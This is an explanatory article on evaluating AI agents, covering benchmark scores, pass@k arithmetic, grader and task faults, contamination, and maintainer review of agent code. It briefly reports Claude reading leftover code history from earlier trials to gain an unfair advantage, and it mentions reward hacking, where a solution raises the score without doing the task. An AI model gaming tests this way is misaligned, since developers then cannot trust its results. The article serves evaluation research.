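# Combining benchmark scores with hands-on assessment of AI agents

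## What a benchmark score and a hands-on assessment each record

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act over many steps. It can open files, run commands or change database records, then look at the result and choose its next step. People who build agents change them constantly and need to know whether each change helped. They can run the agent on a fixed set of tasks and count the successes, which gives a benchmark score. They can also assess it hands-on, by using it or reading its work and forming a judgement. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes automated benchmarks as a common measuring instrument that cannot meet every evaluation objective. Most of the good measurements concern coding agents, because a computer can check code by running it. Findings about them may not apply to an agent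 that writes market research.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent asked to fix a login form that lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty, and lists what an automatic evaluation could check. Two tests try to log in, one with an empty password and one with no password value, and the site must refuse both. Other checks scan the code for style, type and security errors, look for the blocked login in the security log, and confirm that the agent read the login code, edited a file and ran the tests. If the agent does everything correctly, the evaluation records a pass for each check. An experienced colleague who reads the same fix might write that it works, but that the agent pasted the password check into three files and whoever changes the login next year will miss one.

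That remark is invented, but *Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports real ones like it. METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's code passed all of the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers then checked 15 attempts by hand and found none that the project could have merged (taken into its code) without further work. Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and two had other quality problems, a category that includes code that is hard to read or maintain. The reviewers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair one of these four. Four is a tiny sample and the model is old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. But the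 reviewers recorded defects that the projects' tests did not cover.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring what the agent does on them, and a benchmark is an evaluation that people share to compare systems. A task is one problem with a defined starting point and a definition of success. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and evaluators often run several because a language model's output varies from run to run. A grader is whatever scores a trial. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every message, tool call and intermediate result. The outcome is the state of the agent's environment when the trial ends.

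People easily confuse the transcript with the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a travel agent built on a language model may end by saying it has booked the flight. That message is in the transcript, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. A program compares the final database with the one that a correct agent would have left. In one task, the customer ends up returning a water bottle. The program gives a 0 or 1 for whether that return is the only change to the database, and another for whether the agent's messages contain two sums of money that the customer wanted to know. It multiplies the two scores, so the agent must meet both conditions to pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the shop's rules by returning the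 bottle without first asking the customer to confirm, and still pass. Someone would have to read the transcript to notice the violation.

A harness is everything around the model: the prompts, tools, memory and control code. Any score measures the model and the harness together. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Lite with an early harness and 28.3% with another.

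### Three kinds of grader, and two benchmarks

A grader can be a program, a language model or a person. Programs run tests, compare text or query a database. They are fast, cheap and easy to rerun, but they tend to reject valid solutions that their author did not foresee. A language model used as a grader, called an LLM judge, can rate code against a written rubric and might well detect a password check pasted into three files. Its verdicts vary between runs, and evaluators have to check them against human verdicts before relying on them. Human experts usually set the standard for the other two, but they are slower and more expensive. An evaluator can require every grader to accept the work, or require a weighted total of their scores to reach a threshold. According to Anthropic, teams typically grade coding tasks with unit tests for correctness and an LLM judge with a rubric for quality,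 and add other graders only where they need them.

Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from two benchmarks graded by programs. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects. Human developers screened the issues for clear descriptions and fair tests. The agent sees the issue and the code but not the tests. It succeeds if its code passes the tests that failed until the original fix and still passes the tests of existing features.

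Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they carry out through a computer's command line. Each task consists of a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, a test suite and a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). Version 2.0 has 89 tasks in areas such as software engineering, security and data science. In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) presented it as harder and better checked than the first version.

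Scores on either benchmark need a date or version number beside them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. Terminal-Bench's set of command-line tasks keeps changing. According to figures that Terminal-Bench published with version 3.0, Anthropic's model Fable 5 passed 83.8% of version 2.1 and 33.8% of version 3.0. The score fell because the new tasks were harder. For version 4.0, the maintainers removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and changed the time and computing power that agents get. They consider any such change a reason to rerun all affected trials.

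### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The ordinary pass rate, also called pass@1, is the chance that a single trial succeeds. Over k trials of the same task, pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all of them do.

Suppose the agent has a 75% chance of fixing the login on any one trial, and the developer runs it three times. The chance that all three trials fail is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 1.6%, so pass@3 is 98%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, so pass^3 is 42%. A developer with good tests can run the agent three times and keep a fix that passes, so pass@3 is the relevant measure. Pass^3 is more relevant to an airline whose agent changes customers' bookings all day, because the agent needs to get every change right.

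This arithmetic assumes independent trials. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states one condition for this, which is that earlier attempts must leave the environment unchanged for later ones. This condition can fail in practice. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the history of code changes left over from previous trials. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also warns that results from real runs often differ from the pass rate raised to the power k.

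Nobody knows the true 75%, of course. An evaluator has n trials of a task with c successes, and estimates the two quantities by counting. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. Then:

- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With 15 successes in 20 trials and k = 3, there are 1,140 possible groups of three trials. Every trial failed in 10 of these groups and succeeded in 455, which gives 99.1% for pass@3 and 39.9% for pass^3. Cubing the observed 15/20 would give 42%, but on average this shortcut overstates pass^3 when trials are few. Small samples also mislead at the extremes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that zero successes in n trials do not establish a zero chance of success. It also cautions that pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current agent and does not limit what the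 agent could do after more training.

A benchmark's pass rate is an average over tasks, so agents that fail in different ways can have the same score. Suppose one agent has a 75% chance of solving every task, while another always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 75%, but the first has a pass^3 of 42%, while the second has a pass^3 and a pass@3 of 75%. A reader therefore can't calculate pass^3 by cubing the published pass rate; the evaluator has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains why this difference matters to a developer, who can find and address failures that fall on a fixed list of tasks but can't make such targeted repairs if failures can occur on any task.

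Real models differ a lot in this respect. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 office tasks such as refunds, insurance claims and requests for system access. Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be about 0.03%, so its successes must be heavily concentrated in the nearly half of tasks it solved every time. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B had a pass@1 of 51.70%. It solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 trials but only 10.93% all 20 times, so it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on more than three quarters of them. Claude Opus 5's pass@1 was 15 points higher than Qwen's, but its pass^20 was more than four times as high.

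### Construct, measurement, metric and criterion

None of these percentages reflects the colleague's complaint about the pasted password check, and more trials would not help, because the tests don't examine that problem. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 19 people who work on products that use language models, separates four things that discussions of evaluation often treat as one.

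The construct is the quality that somebody cares about. A measurement is any procedure that turns it into something observable, and a metric is a measurement that yields a number. An expert's verdict is therefore a measurement but not a metric. The criterion is the threshold for "good enough". In van der Maden and colleagues' own example, accuracy is the construct, the F1 score (which combines how many of a system's hits are right with how many of the right answers it found) is the metric, and "F1 above 0.95" is the criterion. For the login fix the four might look like this:

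| | Security | Ease of maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Nobody gets in without a valid password | Later developers can change the login safely |
| Measurement | Two attempted logins | A colleague reads the code |
| Metric | Share of tests passed | None, unless the colleague gives a rating |
| Criterion | Both tests pass | The colleague would merge it |

Distinguishing a quality from its measures helps to locate a disagreement. Two people may both want a helpful agent, while one looks at completed tasks and the other at satisfaction ratings. Each measure captures part of helpfulness, and changing the threshold on either will not resolve their disagreement. It is also common to confuse a quality with its measure. Van der Maden and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues in which practitioners, asked about their quality goals, answered with perplexity, a measure of how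 well a model predicts text.

A measurement's construct validity is the degree to which it captures the quality it is named after. The term comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating generative AI is the same sort of problem and needs the same tools. One benefit they see is that people with different perspectives can join the debate about what should count. For example, a support manager can describe a well-handled refund without knowing how to program a grader.

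### Judgements with a method, numbers with opinions in them

Some hands-on assessment is loose, as its reputation suggests, but it doesn't have to be. Vibe-testing, where someone tries a few prompts of their own and goes by their impression, has no fixed procedure. Reading transcripts can also be loose. Anthropic values it for catching subtle problems but notes that coverage is inconsistent and that verdicts vary between reviewers and with fatigue.

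METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a good example of careful hands-on assessment. Four maintainers, who look after open-source projects, reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. They accepted each change or asked for revisions. When they asked for revisions, they chose the main reason from a short list: the change did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor. They also estimated how close the change was to being acceptable, rated their confidence from 1 to 10 and wrote comments.

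METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted about 68%. Some of the rejections reflect disagreement between people, and some may come from the setting, since the maintainers had to work without their usual automatic checks and on old versions of the code. METR counts any change that fails SWE-bench Verified's tests as rejected, then divides an agent's acceptance rate by the 68%, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Few people who vibe-test an agent have a similar baseline for how often they would reject good work.

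That 50% looks like any other score, but it rests partly on opinions. The tests rule out some changes, and the maintainers judge the rest and set the standard for comparison. In the earlier study, METR's reviewers also turned opinions into numbers, by giving each attempt a 0 or a 1 on five kinds of failure. Whether code is "brittle" remains a matter of judgement even after it has been recorded as a 1 and averaged.

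Scores computed by a program also depend on human judgements, made earlier, when the benchmark was built. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 software developers rate 1,699 candidate tasks, from 0 to 3, on how unclear the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating. This screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI concedes that it was probably too strict. Using the majority rating instead would have kept more tasks, which could have changed an agent's pass rate.

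## Where a benchmark score goes wrong, from task to total

To produce a benchmark score, someone chooses the tasks, a computer runs the agent on them, a grader accepts or rejects each result, and a program averages the verdicts. Each stage can add an error even when nobody is trying to raise the score. Some errors make an agent look better or worse than it is, and the total does not show which of them it contains.

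### Tasks that are unusual, faulty or already public

Benchmark builders can include only tasks that a program can grade. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues observe in *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) that SWE-bench tasks come from issues that ended in a cleanly merged fix. Developers also ask agents to design a programming interface, upgrade a library or choose between two ways of structuring a program, and a high SWE-bench score is weak evidence of how well an agent does that kind of work.

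The wording of a task can be unusual too. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has its own benchmark to promote, but its complaint about how Terminal-Bench words its tasks is easy to check. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that asks for a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instruction lists features to leave out, names the NetworkX version that the tests will use for comparison, and requires the new code to run at least 5,000 times faster. Few people write requests like this. An agent could follow such a specification well and still be bad at working out what a user left unsaid.

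Other tasks have the opposite problem, because their tests require something that the instruction omits. In Anthropic's example, a task asks for a script without stating where to save it, but the tests check only one particular place. If a strong model fails every one of many trials, Anthropic advises checking the task and its graders before blaming the model.

OpenAI found many such faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks it had screened in 2024. Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI reported serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of these tasks (59.4%).

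In 49 of the 82, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to add support for Python's type hints to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description did not mention, so a working solution that used another name failed. In 26 more, the tests checked for behaviour that was not in the description. For example, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues with one change. The benchmark described only one of them but tested all three.

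The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model often failed them. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. The best model at that time failed 19.1% of the benchmark, so faulty tasks could account for many of its failures.

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark in February 2026 was contamination, meaning that problems or solutions from a benchmark have entered a model's training data. SWE-bench's issues and fixes are public, and many companies train on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of Django,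 the project the task came from.

OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced original fixes or exact wording from some task descriptions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini supplied the new code and the line numbers where it belonged.

Contamination makes the faulty tests more damaging. When a test requires a name that the task doesn't mention, usually only a model that has memorized the original fix will pass. The score then depends partly on whether the model was trained on the benchmark.

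The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might also have a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals, especially makers of open models, look better than they are. That may be true, but OpenAI's evidence includes its own model, and it published examples that outsiders can compare with the public code.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a benchmark of longer tasks from a wider range of projects, but withdrew that advice five months later. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, and their review put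 the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken.

Some of these faults raise scores. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem the engineers chose most often was weak tests, which accept incomplete fixes. A model that passes 80.3% of the benchmark fails only 19.7%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and memorisation others. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put a note about evidence of memorisation beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score. He also complains that OpenAI published its findings about the two benchmarks without its verdicts on individual tasks, so other people can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores.

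### The computer the agent works on

A sound task can still produce a misleading result if the agent's computer runs out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that when the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, its scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

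The cause was that two systems enforced the same limits with different strictness. Terminal-Bench recommends how much memory and processing power to allow for each task. Anthropic's system gave the agent exactly that amount and shut down its container, the isolated environment it was working in, as soon as the agent used more. The official leaderboard's system allowed agents to exceed the limits briefly.

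Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six settings, from strict resource limits to none. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than with strict ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the changes in the pass rate were small enough to be chance. Most of the trials that had been crashing would have failed anyway. With still more resources, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points and the pass rate rose by almost 4, because the agent could use approaches that the tighter limits had made impossible.

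One task, for instance, involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing the standard Python data science libraries, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they start on the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory. Tight limits therefore favour agents that use few resources, while generous limits favour agents that make good use of heavy tools. Either could be the right test for a particular developer, but the developer can learn little from a score unless the evaluator also states the limits.

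The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the pass rate by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten trials each. Anthropic's staff have also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they have not measured this. They recommend scepticism about leaderboard leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings.

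### Graders that reject good work

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results. Claude Opus 4.5's score on the hardest version rose from 42% to 95% without any change to the model. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard at Princeton University got the 42% using a harness called CORE-Agent and listed it on its page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic then tried the model with Claude Code, Anthropic's own, less constrained harness. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page gives a score of 78% with that harness.

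Some of the remaining failures were grading errors, and correcting them by hand raised the score to 95%. The leaderboard's team checked Carlini's results over three days and announced the outcome in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Of the rise from 42% to 95%, about 36 points came from the harness and 17 from the regrading. Anyone who had relied on the original score would have concluded that the model failed at most of this work.

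CORE-Bench is one case, examined because a score seemed wrong. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, sampled more broadly. They drew 150 trials that five benchmarks had recorded as failures by agents operating websites and desktop programs. Two language models read every transcript, including the screenshots. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the trials, including every one on which the models disagreed.

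The failure verdict was wrong in 23 of the 150 trials, or 15.3%. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task correctly but the grader rejected it. For example, one agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a web forum and was marked as failing. In the other seven, the task was broken. A desktop task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data, and a restaurant search ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA.

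With 150 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 10.4% to 22.0%. Reviewers also differed in how many verdicts they judged wrong. On the 104 trials they all reviewed, which included all the hard cases, the share was 7.7% for one of the language models and 20.2% for one of the human groups. Results varied by benchmark too, and Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 trials from WorkArena, whose grader checks specific records in a business database.

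The 15.3% is a share of failures, so its effect on a score depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, and the rates from this audit apply to its 40 failures. About four of those failures would be correct work, and about two would come from broken tasks. Counting the four as passes and removing the two broken tasks raises the score from 60% to about 65% (64 of 98). A full correction would also need an audit of the 60 passes, but Dong and colleagues examined only failures.

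Two other projects found the same kind of error. Task contributors to *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, read records of the agents' work and found that nine of 168 trials had been wrongly marked as failures. *VeriCUA* (2026) presents an AI system for checking the work of computer-use agents. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the system accepted 28 trials that the official grader had failed, and the official grader was wrong in about 18 of them.

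Such mistakes matter more as agents improve. Real failures become rarer, but a faulty grader keeps rejecting the same correct solutions, so its errors make up a growing share of recorded failures. Better agents may also find solutions that the grader's author did not consider. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

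### One number for the model, the harness and every kind of failure

A total score doesn't show how much of a result came from the model and how much from the harness. Gorinova and colleagues, of the software company Tessl, collected Terminal-Bench scores for Claude Opus 4.6 with nine harnesses. The scores ranged from 58.0% with Claude Code to 79.8% with ForgeCode. The choice of harness made a difference of almost 22 points, so a leaderboard is not simply a ranking of models, though people often read it as one. No single harness is best for every model, because a developer may have trained a model to use tools in a particular way. Claude Code, which produced the lowest score here, had greatly improved the result of Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench.

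A developer who has a score of 58% also needs to know what to fix. In the computer-use audit, Dong and colleagues classified each of the 122 genuine failures by the earliest mistake that made the trial fail:

| Type of mistake | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and feedback | Repeating an action that has no effect | 39.3% |
| Planning | Ignoring a requirement of the task | 35.2% |
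| Carrying out the plan | Clicking the wrong button | 13.9% |
| Other or unclear | | 11.5% |

One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". Training it to click more accurately would not have helped. This trial counts as a 0 in the pass rate, the same as one in which the agent misread the request. The causes assigned to failures are less certain than the pass-or-fail verdicts, because the two language models that labelled the trials agreed only moderately about the causes.

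### What maintainers would merge

In METR's blind review of 296 code changes by AI agents, four maintainers turned down much of the code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Two of them maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one the testing tool pytest. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The agents used five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 (both 2025), and worked on 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

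On average, maintainers would merge the agents' work at a rate 24 percentage points below the automated score. This figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, using the 68% baseline from human-written fixes. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even allowing for inconsistent reviewing.

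The 68% is an estimate from 47 fixes, and METR's confidence intervals leave this uncertainty out. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's averages imply a gap of roughly 16 points at 55% and 30 points at 81%, so the gap is less certain than "24 points" suggests, but it is large across this whole range. METR also tried a more lenient standard, under which a change passed if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human fixes met a standard like this, and the agents still scored about half as high as they did with the automated grader.

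The maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as wordiness or ignored conventions, and others for breaking code elsewhere or leaving the problem unsolved. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its code passed without properly solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, more of the rejected changes were rejected only for code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved that quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. Two agents with similar pass rates could therefore leave a maintainer with different amounts of repair work.

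METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected any change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption by including the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue. Correcting for this error rate made little difference to the gap. OpenAI found many tests that reject good code, but the two results are compatible. OpenAI looked specifically at tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely, and a task can have a faulty test while the agent's code is also wrong.

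METR also tested whether the gap is growing, and the results give little reason to believe that it is. The maintainers' merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so this could easily be chance. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

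The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and revises the code. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and expects that better prompting could remove many of the faults. However, METR also made the comparison easier for the agents by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The study covers one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. The study's percentages should not be applied to current agents without a new study.

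Acceptance rates in ordinary use have also been lower than benchmark scores. Gorinova and colleagues cite research on 456,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) by agents in 61,000 projects. Acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%, at a time when leading scores on SWE-bench Verified exceeded 70%. However, the tasks were different, and a project can reject good code because it does not want the feature.

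### Grading for more than correctness

One answer to METR's finding is to build a grader that checks what maintainers care about. Cognition attempted this with FrontierCode, a benchmark that tests whether a maintainer would merge an agent's work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent has to infer the rest from the code and the project's guidelines.

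For every task the maintainer writes a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. Different kinds of grader check them:

| What the rubric covers | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Runs tests; for complex tasks, a language model first adapts them to the names and structure that the agent chose |
| Existing features still work and the code is tidy | Runs the project's own build, style and error checks |
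| The agent wrote useful tests | Runs those tests on the original code, where they have to fail |
| The change touches only what it needs to | Compares the files and number of lines changed with set limits |
| The code is readable and follows conventions | An LLM judge rates it against written instructions |

Adapting the tests addresses the `get_annotation` problem, since a solution no longer has to fail for using a different function name. Running the agent's tests on the original code is a useful check, because a test that passes before the repair can't be detecting the fault.

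Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning a maintainer would not merge a change that fails it, or a non-blocker, such as a minor point of style. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The login fix from Anthropic's guide pastes the password check into three files, so it could score zero or lose only a few points, depending on how serious the maintainer considers the duplication.

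In one task, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning that a program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for only the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, only the first line will go to the new destination. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the code scores zero even though it behaves correctly today.

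Cognition also tries to catch errors in the rubrics. Each task's author tries to pass it with a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, to guard against reward hacking (raising the score without accomplishing the task). The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it. Lu and colleagues advertise an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but the figure is hard to interpret because they describe it in one place as fewer wrong passes and in another as fewer errors of either kind.

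Version 2.0, from October 2026, has larger tasks, 43% more blockers and more emphasis on thoroughness. If the request mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both. Cognition published these scores, using each model's best setting for reasoning effort:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
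| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The eight models in the table score within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 but are spread over 28 points on version 2.0. SWE-2 falls from third place to sixth, so changing the tasks and criteria affected the models' ranking as well as the overall difficulty.

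A change that fails a blocker gets no points, and one that clears every blocker can still lose points on minor criteria. A score of 45.5% therefore does not mean that a maintainer would merge 45.5% of the changes. The share that clear every blocker is at least 45.5% and could be a good deal higher.

FrontierCode measures more of what METR's maintainers were judging, but it keeps some of the problems of simpler benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the results come from several harnesses, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's own Devin, so the scores still reflect the harness as well as the model. The rubric also fixes one maintainer's standards in advance. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had merged, which suggests that another maintainer might well have accepted the split `LOG_WARNING` message.

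Cognition keeps the tasks private, which makes contamination less likely but prevents outsiders from examining them. Ganhotra objects to similar secrecy around companies' internal benchmarks, such as Cursor's CursorBench. He wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that reports what reviewers found and removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, the builders' steps to prevent leaks, and a second score for any cleaner subset of the tasks.

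### What scores still do well

A benchmark takes a lot of work to build but costs little to rerun. The Princeton leaderboard paid $87.16 to run Opus 4.5 with Claude Code on the hardest version of CORE-Bench. By contrast, METR paid maintainers by the hour to review its 296 changes and would have to pay them again for the next model. Anthropic has found that teams with their own evaluations can move to a new model in days, while competitors without them face weeks of testing.

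A comparison between two versions of an agent can be sound even when both scores are wrong. Suppose a developer runs both versions on the same 100 tasks, with the same computer and grader, and ten of the tasks are impossible. The old version passes 60 tasks and the new one passes 67. On the 90 tasks that can be solved, the pass rates are 67% and 74%, so the original scores of 60% and 67% are too low, but the new version is still ahead by about the same amount.

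The faults do not cancel if they affect one version more than the other. If the new version now installs large libraries, a strict memory limit could make it score worse than the old one, even though it would work better on the customers' larger machines.

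## How an agent is improved step by step against an evaluation

Teams improve agents by making many such comparisons in a row. They run the current version on a set of tasks to get a baseline pass rate, then read transcripts of the failed trials to see what went wrong. They make one change and run the tasks again. If the pass rate rises and nothing else breaks, they keep the change and measure the next one against the new version. Otherwise they undo it and try something else. Developers call this hill-climbing, because it is like climbing a hill in fog by taking only the steps that lead upwards.

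A team could run this loop on impressions alone, and Anthropic has found that manual testing and intuition take young projects surprisingly far. Later, though, users complain that the agent feels worse after an update, and nobody can tell whether it is. With an automatic evaluation, the team can check within hours. The evaluation also gives the team a shared goal. Two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the agent should handle an unusual request, but they have to agree before they can write a task with a pass condition.

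Scores can also reveal improvements too small to notice by hand. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe their work on the coding agent Cursor as mostly stacking small optimisations. Detecting small effects takes many trials, though. If an agent passes about 60% of its trials and the trials are independent, a 20-point difference between two versions is distinguishable from chance, at two standard errors, after about 50 trials of each. A 2-point difference needs about 5,000 trials of each, although running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects.

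### What a team can change

The easiest parts of an agent to change are in the harness, such as the prompt, a tool or the control code. A team can also switch to another model or train the current one further. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that when the company launched web search for Claude, the model kept needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which made the results worse. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool's description. A harness puts tool descriptions into the text the model reads before it acts, so they work as instructions.

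The placement of an instruction also matters. *Tuning the harness, not the model* (Hollon and Tangedipalli, 2026) describes how LangChain, which makes software for building agents, adapted its Deep Agents harness to NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. When the model opened a long file, it read the first page and answered as if that were the whole file. LangChain added a rule to the tool's description telling the model to assume there was more and keep reading if a read returned a full page, but this had no effect. When LangChain moved the same words into the text that the tool returns with each page, the model started reading further.

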